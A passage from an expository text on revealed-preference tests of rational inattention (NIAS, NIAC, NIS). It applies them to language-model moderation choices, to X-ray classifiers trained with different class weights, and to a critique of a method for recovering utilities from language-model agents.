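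The maximum in $V_{ij}$ lets the agent choose a new action for each borrowed answer. In the earlier moderation table, for example, a fifth of the posts that the model passed under the one-point penalty were hateful. At a nine-point penalty, the best use of those answers is to flag every post, including the ones the model had passed.

When each environment gives the same reward for a right answer in either state, and the model does better than chance, NIAC requires only that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. For two rewards $r_1<r_2$ with accuracies $A_1\le A_2$, the extra cost of the more accurate attention lies between $r_1(A_2-A_1)$ and $r_2(A_2-A_1)$. In the ball experiment that Caplin and colleagues reanalysed, accuracy was about 67% when a right answer earned a 5% chance of the prize and 71% when it earned a 40% chance. The extra attention cost subjects the equivalent of between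 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points in their chance of winning the prize. The upper bound is eight times the lower because the larger reward is eight times the smaller. Closer rewards give a narrower range, but they also make the difference in accuracy smaller, so detecting it takes more posts.

These bounds apply to differences in cost. To bound the costs themselves, the researcher has to assume that learning nothing has zero cost. A model that guesses is right half the time, so in the example with accuracies 0.7 and 0.8, the worse attention can't cost more than 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 points. The better attention then costs at most 0.4, and at least 0.1 if no cost is negative.

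### Why NIAS and NIAC are enough

Caplin and Dean proved that a single cost of information can explain all the choices if and only if the data satisfy both NIAS and NIAC. Any agent with such a cost must satisfy NIAC because, in each environment, the attention it chose earns at least as much, after costs, as the attention it chose in the next environment would earn there. Adding these inequalities around a cycle of environments cancels the costs, since each one appears once on each side, and leaves NIAC.

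The model's answers may reveal less than it learned, but any violation found using the revealed information is also a violation under the true information. In the environment where the model gave those answers, the revealed information earns exactly what the model earned. In other environments, it is worth at most as much as the true information. An exchange that looks profitable with the revealed information would therefore be at least as profitable with the true information.

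The proof in the other direction must construct a cost function from the data. Caplin and Dean treat the data as a one-to-one matching between environments and the observed ways of paying attention. NIAC ensures that no rearrangement of this matching would raise total utility. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann showed in 1957 that when factories are matched to sites in the best way, there are prices for the sites at which every factory prefers its own. Caplin and Dean use the corresponding prices in their problem as the costs of attention, and assign an infinite cost to every way of paying attention that never appears in the data. NIAS then ensures that the agent's actions are optimal given what it learned.

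This cost function looks artificial, but requiring it to have three natural properties would not make the test stricter. Caplin and Dean show that any data that pass NIAS and NIAC also fit a cost function under which more information never costs less, learning nothing has zero cost, and an agent can randomise between two kinds of attention for no more than their average cost. (Requiring that more information always cost strictly more does exclude some data.) Passing the test therefore narrows down the form of the cost very little. A cost proportional to the amount of information in nats is one possibility among many, and supporting it takes further tests.

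The result also covers agents that gather information in stages and decide after each stage whether to continue, even if the observer sees only the final choice. A language model that reasons for a variable number of tokens before answering could be described this way. The test becomes stricter if the observer also knows how long the agent searched. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (2020) considers an agent that has a constant cost per observation and stops when it is confident enough. The average number of observations then replaces the unknown cost in the inequalities, so fewer data sets can pass.

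### Attention that is limited but free

An agent with a fixed capacity chooses from a fixed set of ways to learn and pays nothing for any of them. Caplin and colleagues proved that data fit such an agent if and only if they satisfy NIS, which requires for every pair of environments $i$ and $j$, including $i=j$,

$$\sum_{a}\sum_{\omega}P_i(a,\omega)\,u_i(a,\omega)\;\ge\;V_{ij}.$$

The accuracies of 0.7 at one point per answer and 0.8 at two, which passed NIAC, fail this condition. The attention that gave 0.8 was evidently available to the model. If it had been free, the model would also have used it at one point and earned 0.8 instead of 0.7. These data therefore reject capacity-constrained learning but not costly learning.

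NIS implies both NIAS, by setting $i=j$, and NIAC, by summing around a cycle. Data that pass NIS also fit costly learning, because a fixed set of free options is a special kind of cost, zero for everything in the set and infinite for everything outside it. Choices show that attention responds to incentives in a way that free attention can't explain only if they satisfy NIAS and NIAC but violate NIS.

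People often show this combination, and so did the X-ray network described earlier when its training incentives varied. Caplin and colleagues also measure how far data fall short of passing. One of their measures, the improvability efficiency index, is the factor by which the right-hand side of NIS must shrink before every inequality holds, so a value of 1 means the data pass. The index is 0.875 for the example above (0.7 divided by 0.8). It was 0.89 in the ball experiment and 0.67 in a task of counting about 40 dots. When people judged angles it was 0.96, a deviation that chance could easily have produced. Caplin and colleagues suggest that extra effort does little for judgements of angles. People can't recheck an angle on a screen the way they can recount dots.

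If right answers earn the same reward in both states, NIS requires exactly the same average accuracy at every reward, but the answers can still differ between environments. Suppose a model loses two points for a miss and one for a false alarm in the first environment, and the penalties are swapped in the second. The model misses 10% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable ones in the first environment, then misses 30% and wrongly flags 10% in the second. It loses 0.25 points per post in each environment and would lose 0.35 with the attention it used in the other. NIS therefore holds, even though the share of hateful posts the model catches falls from 90% to 70%. A moderator with a fixed capacity could have redirected its attention in this way, so a change in which posts a model gets wrong isn't by itself evidence that attention has a cost.

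### When accuracy does not change

Suppose accuracy is 0.8 at both rewards. The model would earn 2.4 points in total even if it swapped the attention it uses at one reward with the attention it uses at the other, so NIAC and NIS hold with equality. NIAS holds because 0.8 is better than chance. The data pass every test but don't show whether attention is costly. The model may read posts at no cost and have reached its limit. Better attention may exist but cost more than it would earn, which is at most 0.4 points even at the higher reward. Or the model may have ignored the reward.

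Offers of money barely changed the accuracy of the language models that Belotti and colleagues tested. A researcher could truthfully call such a model "consistent with rational inattention", but the same is true of a program that ignores the payoffs and gets more than half its answers right. The description should count as evidence of costly attention only if accuracy changes across environments and the data still pass the test.

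### More than two environments

Comparing environments two at a time isn't always enough. Suppose a platform sorts posts into threats, slurs and sarcasm in equal numbers, and rewards the model differently for each kind in three environments. In each, one kind earns two points for a right answer, one earns one point and one earns nothing:

| Environment | Reward for threats, slurs, sarcasm | Accuracy on threats, slurs, sarcasm |
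|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.75 |
| B | 0, 2, 1 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.60 |
| C | 1, 0, 2 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 |

Over one post of each kind, the model earns 2.2 points in every environment. If it swapped the attention it uses in A and B, it would earn 2.3 in A but only 1.95 in B, so the swap would lower the total. Swapping either of the other two pairs would too. But if it used B's attention in A, C's in B and A's in C, it would earn 2.3 in each. The total would rise from 6.6 to 6.9, so NIAC fails. The model sensibly concentrates on the kind of post worth the most points but neglects the kind worth the second most.

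Ten environments contain more than a million such cycles, so nobody checks them one by one. The practical method treats the environments as points in a network, with an arrow from each to every other. The length of the arrow from $i$ to $j$ is

$$w_{ij}=V_{ii}-V_{ij},$$

the utility that environment $i$ would lose by using what the model learned in $j$. A negative length means that it would gain. If NIAS holds, then NIS says that no arrow is negative, and NIAC says that no closed cycle has a negative total. *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP* (2015) describes the same idea for bidding data, where a search for negative cycles takes a time proportional to the cube of the number of observations.

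A standard method is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which *Remarks on the Afriat's theorem and the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (2013) mentions in connection with this type of condition. It finds the shortest route between every two points by asking whether a detour through a third would be shorter. With the lengths in a table `d` and zeros on its diagonal, the whole procedure is:

```
for j in range(n):
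    for i in range(n):
        for k in range(n):
            d[i][k] = min(d[i][k], d[i][j] + d[j][k])
```

If any diagonal entry ends up below zero, the data contain a negative cycle and fail NIAC. The check takes 1,000 steps for ten environments.

If the data pass, the finished table also gives the tightest bounds on cost. Let $K_i$ be the cost of the attention that the model used in environment $i$. The model chose that attention over the attention it used in environment $k$, so $K_i-K_k$ can't exceed $w_{ik}$, and chains of such comparisons can lower the limit. Suppose rewards of 1, 2 and 4 points produce accuracies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. Comparing only the lowest and highest rewards puts the cost of the extra attention between 0.15 and 0.60 points. But the steps from 0.70 to 0.80 and from 0.80 to 0.85 each cost between 0.1 and 0.2 points, so the total must lie between 0.2 and 0.4,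 which are the bounds the algorithm returns.

Data that pass the test also limit which new choices would be consistent with it. If accuracy is 0.7 at 1 point and 0.8 at 2 points, then accuracy at 1.5 points must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, or the combined data will fail NIAC. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes this kind of forecast for consumer choices, where the forecast is the set of all responses that would keep the data consistent. Holding back one environment and checking the forecast against it is more informative than reporting only that the original data passed.

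### The link to consumer theory

The forecast for consumers relies on the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals that the shopper likes the first at least as much. Under GARP, these comparisons can't form a cycle if the shopper could have saved money at any step by buying the other basket. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function explains the purchases if and only if GARP holds.

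Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) proved that NIAC is a special case of this axiom. Their general version lets the researcher multiply the utilities in each environment by a separate positive number, and NIAC is the case where all those numbers equal one. An exchange violates NIAC if it raises total utility, even if it lowers utility in some environments. The general version fails only when an exchange raises utility in at least one environment and lowers it in none.

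The accuracies of 0.8 at one point and 0.7 at two, which fail NIAC, pass the looser test. If a point matters three times as much to the agent in the one-point environment, the extra attention is worth up to 0.3 there and 0.2 in the two-point environment, so a cost of 0.25 explains both choices. NIAC assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere. Paying human subjects in chances of a prize gives some grounds for this assumption. It is much less secure for a language model given "two points" in a prompt, where a failure of NIAC might reflect a misinterpreted scale rather than misplaced attention.

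Also running the looser test can help tell these apart, but only if the penalties for the two errors change relative to each other. When both rewards rise together, the looser test can't fail, because any exchange of attention lowers the expected points in the environment that loses the higher accuracy. The test can fail if, say, a model catches more hateful posts when false alarms carry the larger penalty and fewer when misses do. Exchanging its attention between the two environments would then raise the expected points in both, and no rescaling of the points could explain its choices.

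### Sampling error

The theorems apply to true probabilities, which a study can only estimate from counts. Estimation error matters most when true accuracy doesn't change with the reward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is the same at four rewards, so that it satisfies NIAC exactly. The measured accuracies will still differ slightly by chance, and they will fall in the same order as the rewards only one time in 24, so a researcher who applied the inequalities directly to the counts would report a failure about 96% of the time.

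Something like this happened in an experiment in which people judged whether a display contained more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. According to Caplin and colleagues, accuracy rose from 63% at the lowest reward to 69% at the second highest, then fell to 68% at the highest. The raw data therefore fail NIAC. But each person made only three choices at the second-highest reward and two at the highest, and the drop isn't significant (*p* = 0.21). The overall rise in accuracy is significant, so the data do reject NIS.

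For a single exchange, the uncertainty is easy to compute, because the gain is a weighted sum of the measured frequencies as long as the best use of each answer stays the same. Take the accuracies of 0.8 at one point and 0.7 at two, each measured on 200 different posts. Exchanging attention gains 0.1 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}}\approx 0.043.$$

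The gain is 2.3 standard errors above zero, which is reasonable evidence against NIAC. With 50 posts per environment, the same accuracies would put the gain only 1.2 standard errors above zero, which would be weak evidence.

The NIAS test needs the same care. In the earlier moderation table, the model passed 340 posts under the nine-point penalty, and 40 of them (11.8%) were hateful. This is slightly above the 10% threshold, so the counts violate NIAS. The model lost 0.56 points per post, when it could have lost 0.50 by flagging every post. But the standard error of this 0.06-point difference is also about 0.06, so a new sample of posts could easily reverse the result.

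With many environments, the worst cycle in the data will often look negative by chance because there are so many cycles to choose from. Borrowed information creates a similar bias when a revealed posterior lies near a threshold, because the maximum in $V_{ij}$ selects whichever use of the answers happened to do better in the sample. Testing each inequality separately at the 5% level would therefore produce too many false alarms. Caplin and colleagues instead use a Wald test to check whether the measured frequencies, taken together, lie further from the permitted set than chance would explain. When rewards are equal in both states, they test NIS by checking whether accuracy is the same at every reward level.

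If the model judges the same posts in every environment, a shuffling test is simpler and needs no formula for the standard error. If the payoffs make no difference, the answers to a post are interchangeable between environments. The researcher shuffles each post's answers across environments, recomputes the rise in accuracy from the lowest reward to the highest, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the real rise exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

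Failing to reject NIAC is weak evidence, because a small enough study will never reject anything. A convincing case for costly attention requires both that accuracy rises significantly with the reward, which rejects NIS, and that no exchange of attention would raise the total by more than sampling error allows. Researchers should also test each model separately, because pooling can hide failures. If one model's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 with the reward and another's falls from 0.75 to 0.70, their average rises from 0.675 to 0.75 and passes NIAC, although the second model fails it.

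## What happened when a network's training incentives were changed

A penalty stated in a prompt may give a model no incentive, but training can build the penalty into the network's weights. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, the X-ray study mentioned earlier, Caplin and colleagues trained the same pneumonia detector under three different penalties. They then tested whether the results were consistent with a fixed capacity for learning or with a cost of learning.

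### The loss function as a payoff

A loss function scores how bad each prediction is, given the truth. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. In the theory's terms, the loss is negative utility. Because the experimenter chooses the loss function, they don't have to assume how much the learner values a prize or points in a prompt.

The network, CheXNeXt, has 121 layers and gives each chest X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. The score is the action and the true diagnosis is the state. Caplin and colleagues used 112,120 X-rays with automatically generated labels, which they took to be correct. Only 1.3% of the images had the pneumonia label. For a score $a$ and a label $y$ (1 for pneumonia, 0 otherwise), the loss was

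$$L_\beta(a,y)=-\beta\,y\log a-(1-\beta)(1-y)\log(1-a).$$

The class weight β sets how much the pneumonia images count. At 0.5, images with and without pneumonia count equally. At 0.99, an error on a pneumonia image counts 99 times as much as the same error on an image without pneumonia. Engineers often use such weights when one class is rare, and an earlier version of this detector used a weight of about 0.99. Caplin and colleagues compared weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99.

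Training has a random element, so two networks trained with the same weight still differ. The team therefore trained at least 400 networks at each weight (the article gives 400 in one place and 480 in another). For each X-ray, they averaged the scores from networks that had not been trained on it.

### Scores that followed the weights

Suppose that, given what the network has learned, an X-ray has probability γ of showing pneumonia. The score with the lowest expected loss is then

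$$a_\beta(\gamma)=\frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\beta-\gamma+2\beta\gamma}.$$

With equal weights, this is γ. At a weight of 0.99, an X-ray with a 1% chance of pneumonia should get a score of 0.0099/0.0198 = 0.5, and one with a 10% chance should get 0.92. A doctor who read these scores as probabilities would greatly overestimate the risk of pneumonia.

For each weight, Caplin and colleagues sorted the scores into ten groups and compared the average score in each group with the share of images that had the pneumonia label. The averages lay near the curve the formula predicted at all three weights, and near the plain probabilities for networks trained with equal weights. This is their evidence for NIAS, which they call loss calibration in this setting. The evidence is a graph rather than a formal test. Averaging over many networks probably improved the fit, since single deep networks are often overconfident.

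The formula can also convert a score back into a probability. A score of 0.5 from a network trained with a weight of 0.99 implies a 1% chance of pneumonia, for which the best score at a weight of 0.7 would be 0.023. Converting scores this way let the team evaluate every network with every loss function and compare what the networks had learned, regardless of which scores each network's training had rewarded.

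### The network that had learned most

The table gives the average losses, multiplied by 100. Each row uses one loss function, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Weight in the loss function | Network trained at 0.7 | Network trained at 0.9 | Network trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

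The network trained at 0.7 has the lowest loss in every row. It did better than the network trained at 0.99 even on the 0.99 loss function. If both ways of learning had been available at no cost, training at 0.99 should have produced the one with the lower loss on that function. The data therefore violate NIS. Caplin and colleagues resampled the X-rays 10,000 times to estimate the sampling error, corrected for testing several inequalities at once, and rejected capacity-constrained learning with *p* = 0.001.

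The differences are very small, though. Under the 0.7 loss function, a program that gave every X-ray the same score would have a loss of at least about 4.0. The networks reduced this by less than 0.3, and the best and worst of them differed by under 5% of that reduction. With gaps this small, slight errors in converting the scores also matter. If the 0.99 network's scores deviated slightly from the formula, the table would understate what that network had learned, and a close match on a graph can't rule this out.

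### How well the data support a cost

Costly learning allows the 0.7 network to be better by every standard, provided that its advantage is largest under the loss function it was trained on. NIAC tests this by checking that exchanging networks between loss functions does not lower the total loss. In units of 0.00001, using the 0.9 network under the 0.7 loss function raises the loss by 2.548, and using the 0.7 network under the 0.9 loss function lowers it by 2.529. The exchange therefore raises the total loss by 0.019, so the data pass by less than 1% of the amounts compared. The margin is wider for the 0.9 and 0.99 networks, where the exchange adds 9.938 and subtracts 4.463.

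Data pass NIAC if the observed matching of networks to loss functions has the lowest total loss of all possible matchings. There are six ways to match three networks to three loss functions, and unless there is a tie, exactly one of them passes. Networks matched at random would thus pass one time in six. Caplin and colleagues argue that their test was powerful because the data would have failed under any other matching, but this is true of any data that pass without a tie.

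A footnote reports that the condition held in only 53% of the redrawn samples. A different set of X-rays would therefore have produced a violation almost half the time, as we would expect if the 0.7 and 0.9 networks were really tied. Caplin and colleagues are right that the data don't reject costly learning, but the data offer little support for it either. The case against a fixed capacity is much stronger.

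### The same tests on people

People deviate from a fixed capacity by much more than the network did. Of the tasks described earlier, counting dots produced the largest deviation in the 2026 version of *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, by Caplin and colleagues. 81 people judged whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, and they were about 24 percentage points more accurate in the top quarter of rewards than in the bottom quarter. The same people judged angles no more accurately in the top quarter than in the bottom one.

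As with angles, the test did not reject a fixed capacity for arithmetic. In that task, 55 people decided whether three or four of seven equations were correct, and their accuracy rose only from 83% to 84% when the reward rose from a 5% to a 95% chance of a prize. Since most answers were already right at the low reward, people may simply have had little room to improve. In the shapes task, the test rejected a fixed capacity at all four levels of difficulty, but accuracy responded more to rewards in the easier versions.

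In the ball-counting task, people's improvement over guessing was about a third smaller at the lowest reward than at the highest. By comparison, the network trained at 0.99 achieved a loss reduction only about 3% smaller than that of the network trained at 0.7. Such a small deviation was detectable only because there were so many X-rays.

The experiments on people and on networks also changed incentives in different ways. People earned more for a right answer in either state, so the theory of costly learning predicted that their accuracy would rise. A class weight changes how heavily one error is penalized relative to the other, and therefore which information is worth having, so the theory alone could not predict which of the three networks would learn the most.

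### Why the costs are "pseudo"

If a single cost of learning explains the table, the cost of what the 0.7 network learned must be between 2.529 and 2.548 units higher than the 0.9 network's cost, which must be between 4.463 and 9.938 units higher than the 0.99 network's. The first range is narrow only because the data almost failed the test, so it should not be read as a precise measurement.

For people, the cost could be the time and effort of counting again. The networks all had the same layers, trained on the same images and did the same arithmetic for each one, so they have no obvious equivalent, and the cost is only a pseudo-cost. Caplin and colleagues compare it with implicit regularisation. Large networks often do well on new images even when the loss function contains no penalty for complexity, and one explanation is that the training algorithm favours simpler solutions, as if the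 loss contained an extra term for complexity. A pseudo-cost is a similar extra term for the information in the predictions.

Real resources could still play a part. Training ended when the loss on a separate set of images stopped improving, so the class weight may have affected how many times a network went through the data. Caplin and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

Ordinary statistical noise could also explain the result. Each training set contained about 1,000 pneumonia images. At a weight of 0.99, these images carry 56% of the total weight in the loss, compared with 3% at 0.7. Their peculiarities therefore have more influence on the network, which may then predict less well on new images. A researcher could describe the result as a cost of learning, but that would not identify the cause.

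### Weights that weaken the incentive to learn

The X-ray results suggest that weighting errors during training can be a mistake even for someone who cares about the weighted errors. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained some networks with one class weighted 99 times as heavily as any other, and others with equal weights. After training, they adjusted the equally weighted networks' scores for the 99-to-1 weights and judged both groups by the weighted loss.

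Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in every case. The loss was 7.0% lower for pneumonia and between 1.4% and 6.2% lower for three other chest conditions. Autor and colleagues also used transformers to classify two sets of everyday photographs, and there the loss was 27% lower when the heavy weight was on cats and 15% lower when it was on maple trees. The effect on final classifications was smaller. Their usefulness, measured with the same weights, rose by 5.8% for pneumonia but did not rise for two of the other conditions.

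Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two tasks, learning about an image and choosing a score for it. Suppose better learning would raise an X-ray's probability of pneumonia from 20% to 80%. With equal weights, the best score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but with 99-to-1 weights it rises only from 0.96 to 0.997. The weights correctly push scores up, but the network then gains little from telling these two cases apart. At extreme probabilities, the weights can strengthen the incentive to learn. This may apply to many of the X-rays, since only 0.3% of the training images in this study showed pneumonia.

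The paper also addresses the objection that weighted training is simply noisier. It argues that if this were so, equal-weight training would win even without the adjustment, and it doesn't. This argument is unconvincing because unadjusted scores are wrong for the weighted loss however much the network has learned.

The theoretical paper *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats training as a choice of how much costly information to acquire. In this model, if weighting the loss lowers the value of additional information, the network learns less, and no later adjustment can restore what it failed to learn. With two classes, weighting lowers that value, compared with an ordinary loss where both weights equal 1, whenever neither new weight exceeds 1. If either weight exceeds 1, the value may not fall, and weighting might even increase learning.

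Gans's formulas also help explain the near tie between the 0.7 and 0.9 networks. The 0.9 loss function rewards additional information more for X-rays with less than about a 4.5% chance of pneumonia, and the 0.7 loss function rewards it more for the rest. These differences can largely cancel out, so the two weights were a poor choice for testing whether a network learns more when additional information is rewarded more.

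Evidence from other classifiers is mixed. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) reports the opposite result for simple models trained on 500 examples: building the costs into training worked better than adjusting afterwards. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), weighted training brought no consistent benefit on real data. The case closest to moderating posts is *Baszta* (2026), on a classifier for unsafe Polish text. Changing only the classifier's class weights improved its results on texts like those in training, but worsened its results on other texts and made its stated probabilities less accurate.

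### From retraining to prompting

The pseudo-costs in the X-ray study are costs of training. Once training ends, the network does the same arithmetic on every image and cannot respond to a payoff. A prompt changes a language model's input but not its weights, so if the model flags more posts when the prompt mentions a nine-point penalty, it is using a response it learned earlier. Any cost inferred from its answers is a cost of answering, and the X-ray results don't indicate how large that would be.

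No published study appears to have retrained a language model under several loss functions and then tested the results for NIAS, NIAC and NIS. The closest is the work by Mohamadi and colleagues on penalties for wrong answers. Besides the mathematics experiment described earlier, they trained six copies of a small model on logic puzzles, with penalties from 0 to 20, and scored each copy under every penalty. The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when scored with no penalty but −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 when the penalty was 20. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 abstained from every puzzle and so scored zero.

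These scores are inconsistent with a fixed capacity, because the copy trained at a penalty of 10 did better at 20 than the copy trained at 20. But the pair passes NIAC. Swapping the two copies can't raise the total score, since the answers of the copy trained at 10 are worth at least as much at the lower penalty. A researcher could therefore report costly learning when the likelier explanation is that training got stuck. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute such mismatches to chance and imperfect training. Distinguishing those causes from a stable pseudo-cost would require many runs at each penalty, as in the X-ray study.

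A penalty doesn't always work as an incentive, even in training. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced an earlier failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO generates several answers to each question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, each right answer counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73, whether the penalty is one point or nine. The size of the penalty affects these values only in groups that also include abstentions. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division for their puzzles.

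He and colleagues removed the step and trained a single model to follow an accuracy target in the prompt. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. So a prompt can work as an incentive if the model has been trained to respond to it. Abstaining on the most doubtful questions would also raise accuracy, so the increase doesn't show that the model processed the questions more thoroughly.

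Their study also roughly parallels *Misaligned by Design*. They compared their method, which builds the target into training, with one that trains a model to state its confidence and applies the target afterwards. On a score that combines accuracy with the number of questions answered, applying the target afterwards did better for the smaller of two models (0.235 against 0.214), and building it into training did better for the larger (0.261 against 0.236). When the models had to answer every question, the two methods were equally accurate at both sizes and within one percentage point of ordinary training, so training with penalties had not noticeably reduced what these models learned.

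## Reconstructing a utility function from a language model's choices

The tests described so far need a utility for every answer in every state. A training loss supplies one, and a prompt can state one, though a model may not act on it. Some researchers have therefore tried to infer both the utilities and the cost of attention from the model's choices. Jain and Krishnamurthy did this for language-model agents and concluded that the agents are rationally inattentive Bayesian utility maximisers. However, the method allows a different utility function in every environment, so any set of answers leads to the same conclusion.

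### A language model attached to a Bayesian engine

Jain and Krishnamurthy use the term "large language model agent" for two kinds of system. The first, which they built, combines a language model with a separate program called the Bayesian engine. In the hate-speech version, the language model reads a comment and answers six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the comment is insulting, dehumanises someone or promotes violence. A fixed rule keeps only the most severe category present, which reduces 64 possible sets of answers to six values. The Bayesian engine stores a prior and a table of how likely each value is in each state. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The second kind is a language model alone, whose answers count directly as its actions.

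The engine maximises expected utility because its designers programmed it to. If its table of likelihoods is accurate, its choices will satisfy NIAS under the utility they gave it, no matter how badly the language model reads. Even if the model answered the six questions at random, the engine would correctly choose using only the prior. Passing NIAS is therefore weak evidence about the language model inside the built agent. A language model alone has no programmed utility, so finding that its choices fit one would be informative.

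The built agent also has no component that weighs the value of information against its cost. Jain and Krishnamurthy rely on the analogy with transformer attention for that part of the theory.

### Solving for utilities and costs together

The method starts from the same state-dependent choice data as before. For each environment $i$, the unknowns are now a utility $u_i(a,\omega)$ for every answer in every state and a cost $K_i$ for the attention the model used. (Jain and Krishnamurthy write $r$ and $z$ for these.) NIAS keeps its earlier form, with these unknown utilities in place of the known ones. With $V_{ij}$ again standing for the most an agent could earn with environment $i$'s payoffs and environment $j$'s information, NIAC becomes

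$$V_{ij}-K_j\;\le\;V_{ii}-K_i$$

for every pair of environments. With the costs written out, there is no need to check longer cycles.

With six states and six answers, each environment has 36 utilities and one cost, so two environments have 74 unknowns. NIAS gives 30 inequalities per environment, and NIAC gives one in each direction between the two environments, for a total of 62. The feasibility check uses a solver to look for any values that satisfy all of them. If the solver finds some, Jain and Krishnamurthy classify the agent as a rationally inattentive utility maximiser.

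Many utility functions usually satisfy the inequalities. One way to choose among them is to take the max-margin solution, which satisfies the inequalities with as much room to spare as possible. Another is to set the required margins by hand and find the sparsest solution by minimising the sum of the absolute utilities. This pushes many utilities to zero, and those that remain nonzero are meant to identify the combinations of state and answer that matter most to the agent.

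The solution also yields a cost for ways of paying attention that the agent never used. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, who had earlier applied the method to image classifiers, give the formula. For any candidate way of paying attention $P$,

$$K(P)=\max_i\,\bigl[K_i+V_i(P)-V_{ii}\bigr],$$

where $V_i(P)$ is the most the agent could earn in environment $i$ with the information from $P$. This is the lowest cost at which the agent would never prefer $P$ to what it actually did. In the main text of Jain and Krishnamurthy, the observed choices appear in the formula where the candidate should be. The last two terms then cancel whenever NIAS holds, and the "cost function" reduces to a single number, the largest $K_i$. The proof in their appendix has the correct version.

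### The hate-speech and product-review experiments

In the first example, an agent built with a LLaMA model sorts texts into six levels of hate speech, from 0 (not hateful) to 5. Jain and Krishnamurthy collected 200 pairs, each consisting of a text's true level and the agent's answer, and computed the max-margin utilities. The utilities were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and highest for correctly labelling level 5. Jain and Krishnamurthy interpret this as a sign that the agent puts the most value on recognising the most toxic texts.

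The example's description omits the number of environments and how they differed, although the theorem requires at least two. The sample is also small. If there were two environments and equal numbers of texts at each level, 200 pairs would give about 17 texts per level in each environment. A share of 50% measured on 17 texts has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The precision of the frequencies depends on how many answers the researcher collects, not on the amount of text used to train the model. Jain and Krishnamurthy argue that sample size doesn't restrict the method because language models train on enormous corpora, though they acknowledge that estimating the frequencies from a finite sample introduces errors.

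Their later hate-speech experiments use a Mixtral model, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 and ChatGPT-4o. The state there describes a user rather than a single text, and each artificial user has 100 comments taken from a dataset of labelled posts. For a hateful user, the engine's cost function is the distance between the true level and the answer, plus one if the agent answers "not hateful". For a user who is not hateful, it is zero whatever the answer. Answering "not hateful" is therefore never better than answering "level 1", which lowers the function by two for any hateful user and leaves it unchanged for the others. Yet in the experiments, chains of agents that see each other's answers often settle on "not hateful", so the experiments presumably used a different function from the printed one.

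A built agent is a good test of the method because its designers know its utility function and can compare it with the recovered one. Jain and Krishnamurthy report no such comparison.

The numerical evidence for their conclusion comes from a language model on its own, ChatGPT-4o-mini, and uses product reviews instead of hate speech. The state is whether an Amazon product is good or bad, judged by its average rating over at least 1,000 ratings. The model answers three yes-or-no questions about a review: whether it praises the product's durability, whether the product met expectations and whether the reviewer would recommend it. The actions are the eight possible sets of answers. The review's star rating defines the environment, so all one-star reviews form one environment. With five environments, there are 85 unknowns and 300 inequalities. The recovered utilities hardly differed between good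 and bad products in the one-star environment, and differed more as the star rating rose.

These answers are hard to interpret as choices under a payoff. The model described what a review said, and the prompt mentioned no reward and did not ask the model to judge the product. The star rating changes the text the model reads but not the payoff from an answer. The method also assumes the same prior in every environment, but the prior probably changes with the star rating, since bad products attract more one-star reviews. A simpler explanation for the pattern in the utilities is that one-star reviews contain complaints whether the product is good or bad, so the model's answers to them reveal little about the product's quality.

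### Why any set of choices passes

Even a perfectly designed experiment would have produced the same verdict. For any data at all, write $P_i(\omega\mid a)$ for the revealed posterior and set

$$u_i(a,\omega)=2P_i(\omega\mid a)-\sum_{\omega'}P_i(\omega'\mid a)^2,\qquad K_i=\sum_a P_i(a)\sum_\omega P_i(\omega\mid a)^2.$$

This utility is the quadratic scoring rule, which people use to reward weather forecasters for honest probabilities. Here each answer acts as a forecast, namely the revealed posterior that goes with it. Take the posts that received answer $a$ in environment $j$, and suppose the agent gave them answer $b$ under environment $i$'s utilities. Multiplying out gives its expected utility:

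$$\sum_\omega P_j(\omega\mid a)\,u_i(b,\omega)=\sum_\omega P_j(\omega\mid a)^2-\sum_\omega\bigl[P_j(\omega\mid a)-P_i(\omega\mid b)\bigr]^2.$$

The last sum is never negative. When $i=j$, it is zero for $b=a$, so no other answer does better and NIAS holds. It follows that $V_{ii}=K_i$. When the environments differ, the same equation shows that $V_{ij}$ can't exceed $K_j$. So $V_{ij}-K_j\le 0=V_{ii}-K_i$, and NIAC holds as well. (If the model never gives a particular answer, any distribution can stand in for the missing posterior.)

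Consider the earlier example of a model that is right 80% of the time when a right answer earns one point and 70% of the time when it earns two. With the payoffs taken from the prompt, these choices violate NIAC. The construction gives the following values instead:

| Points in the prompt | Accuracy | Utility if right | Utility if wrong | Cost of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
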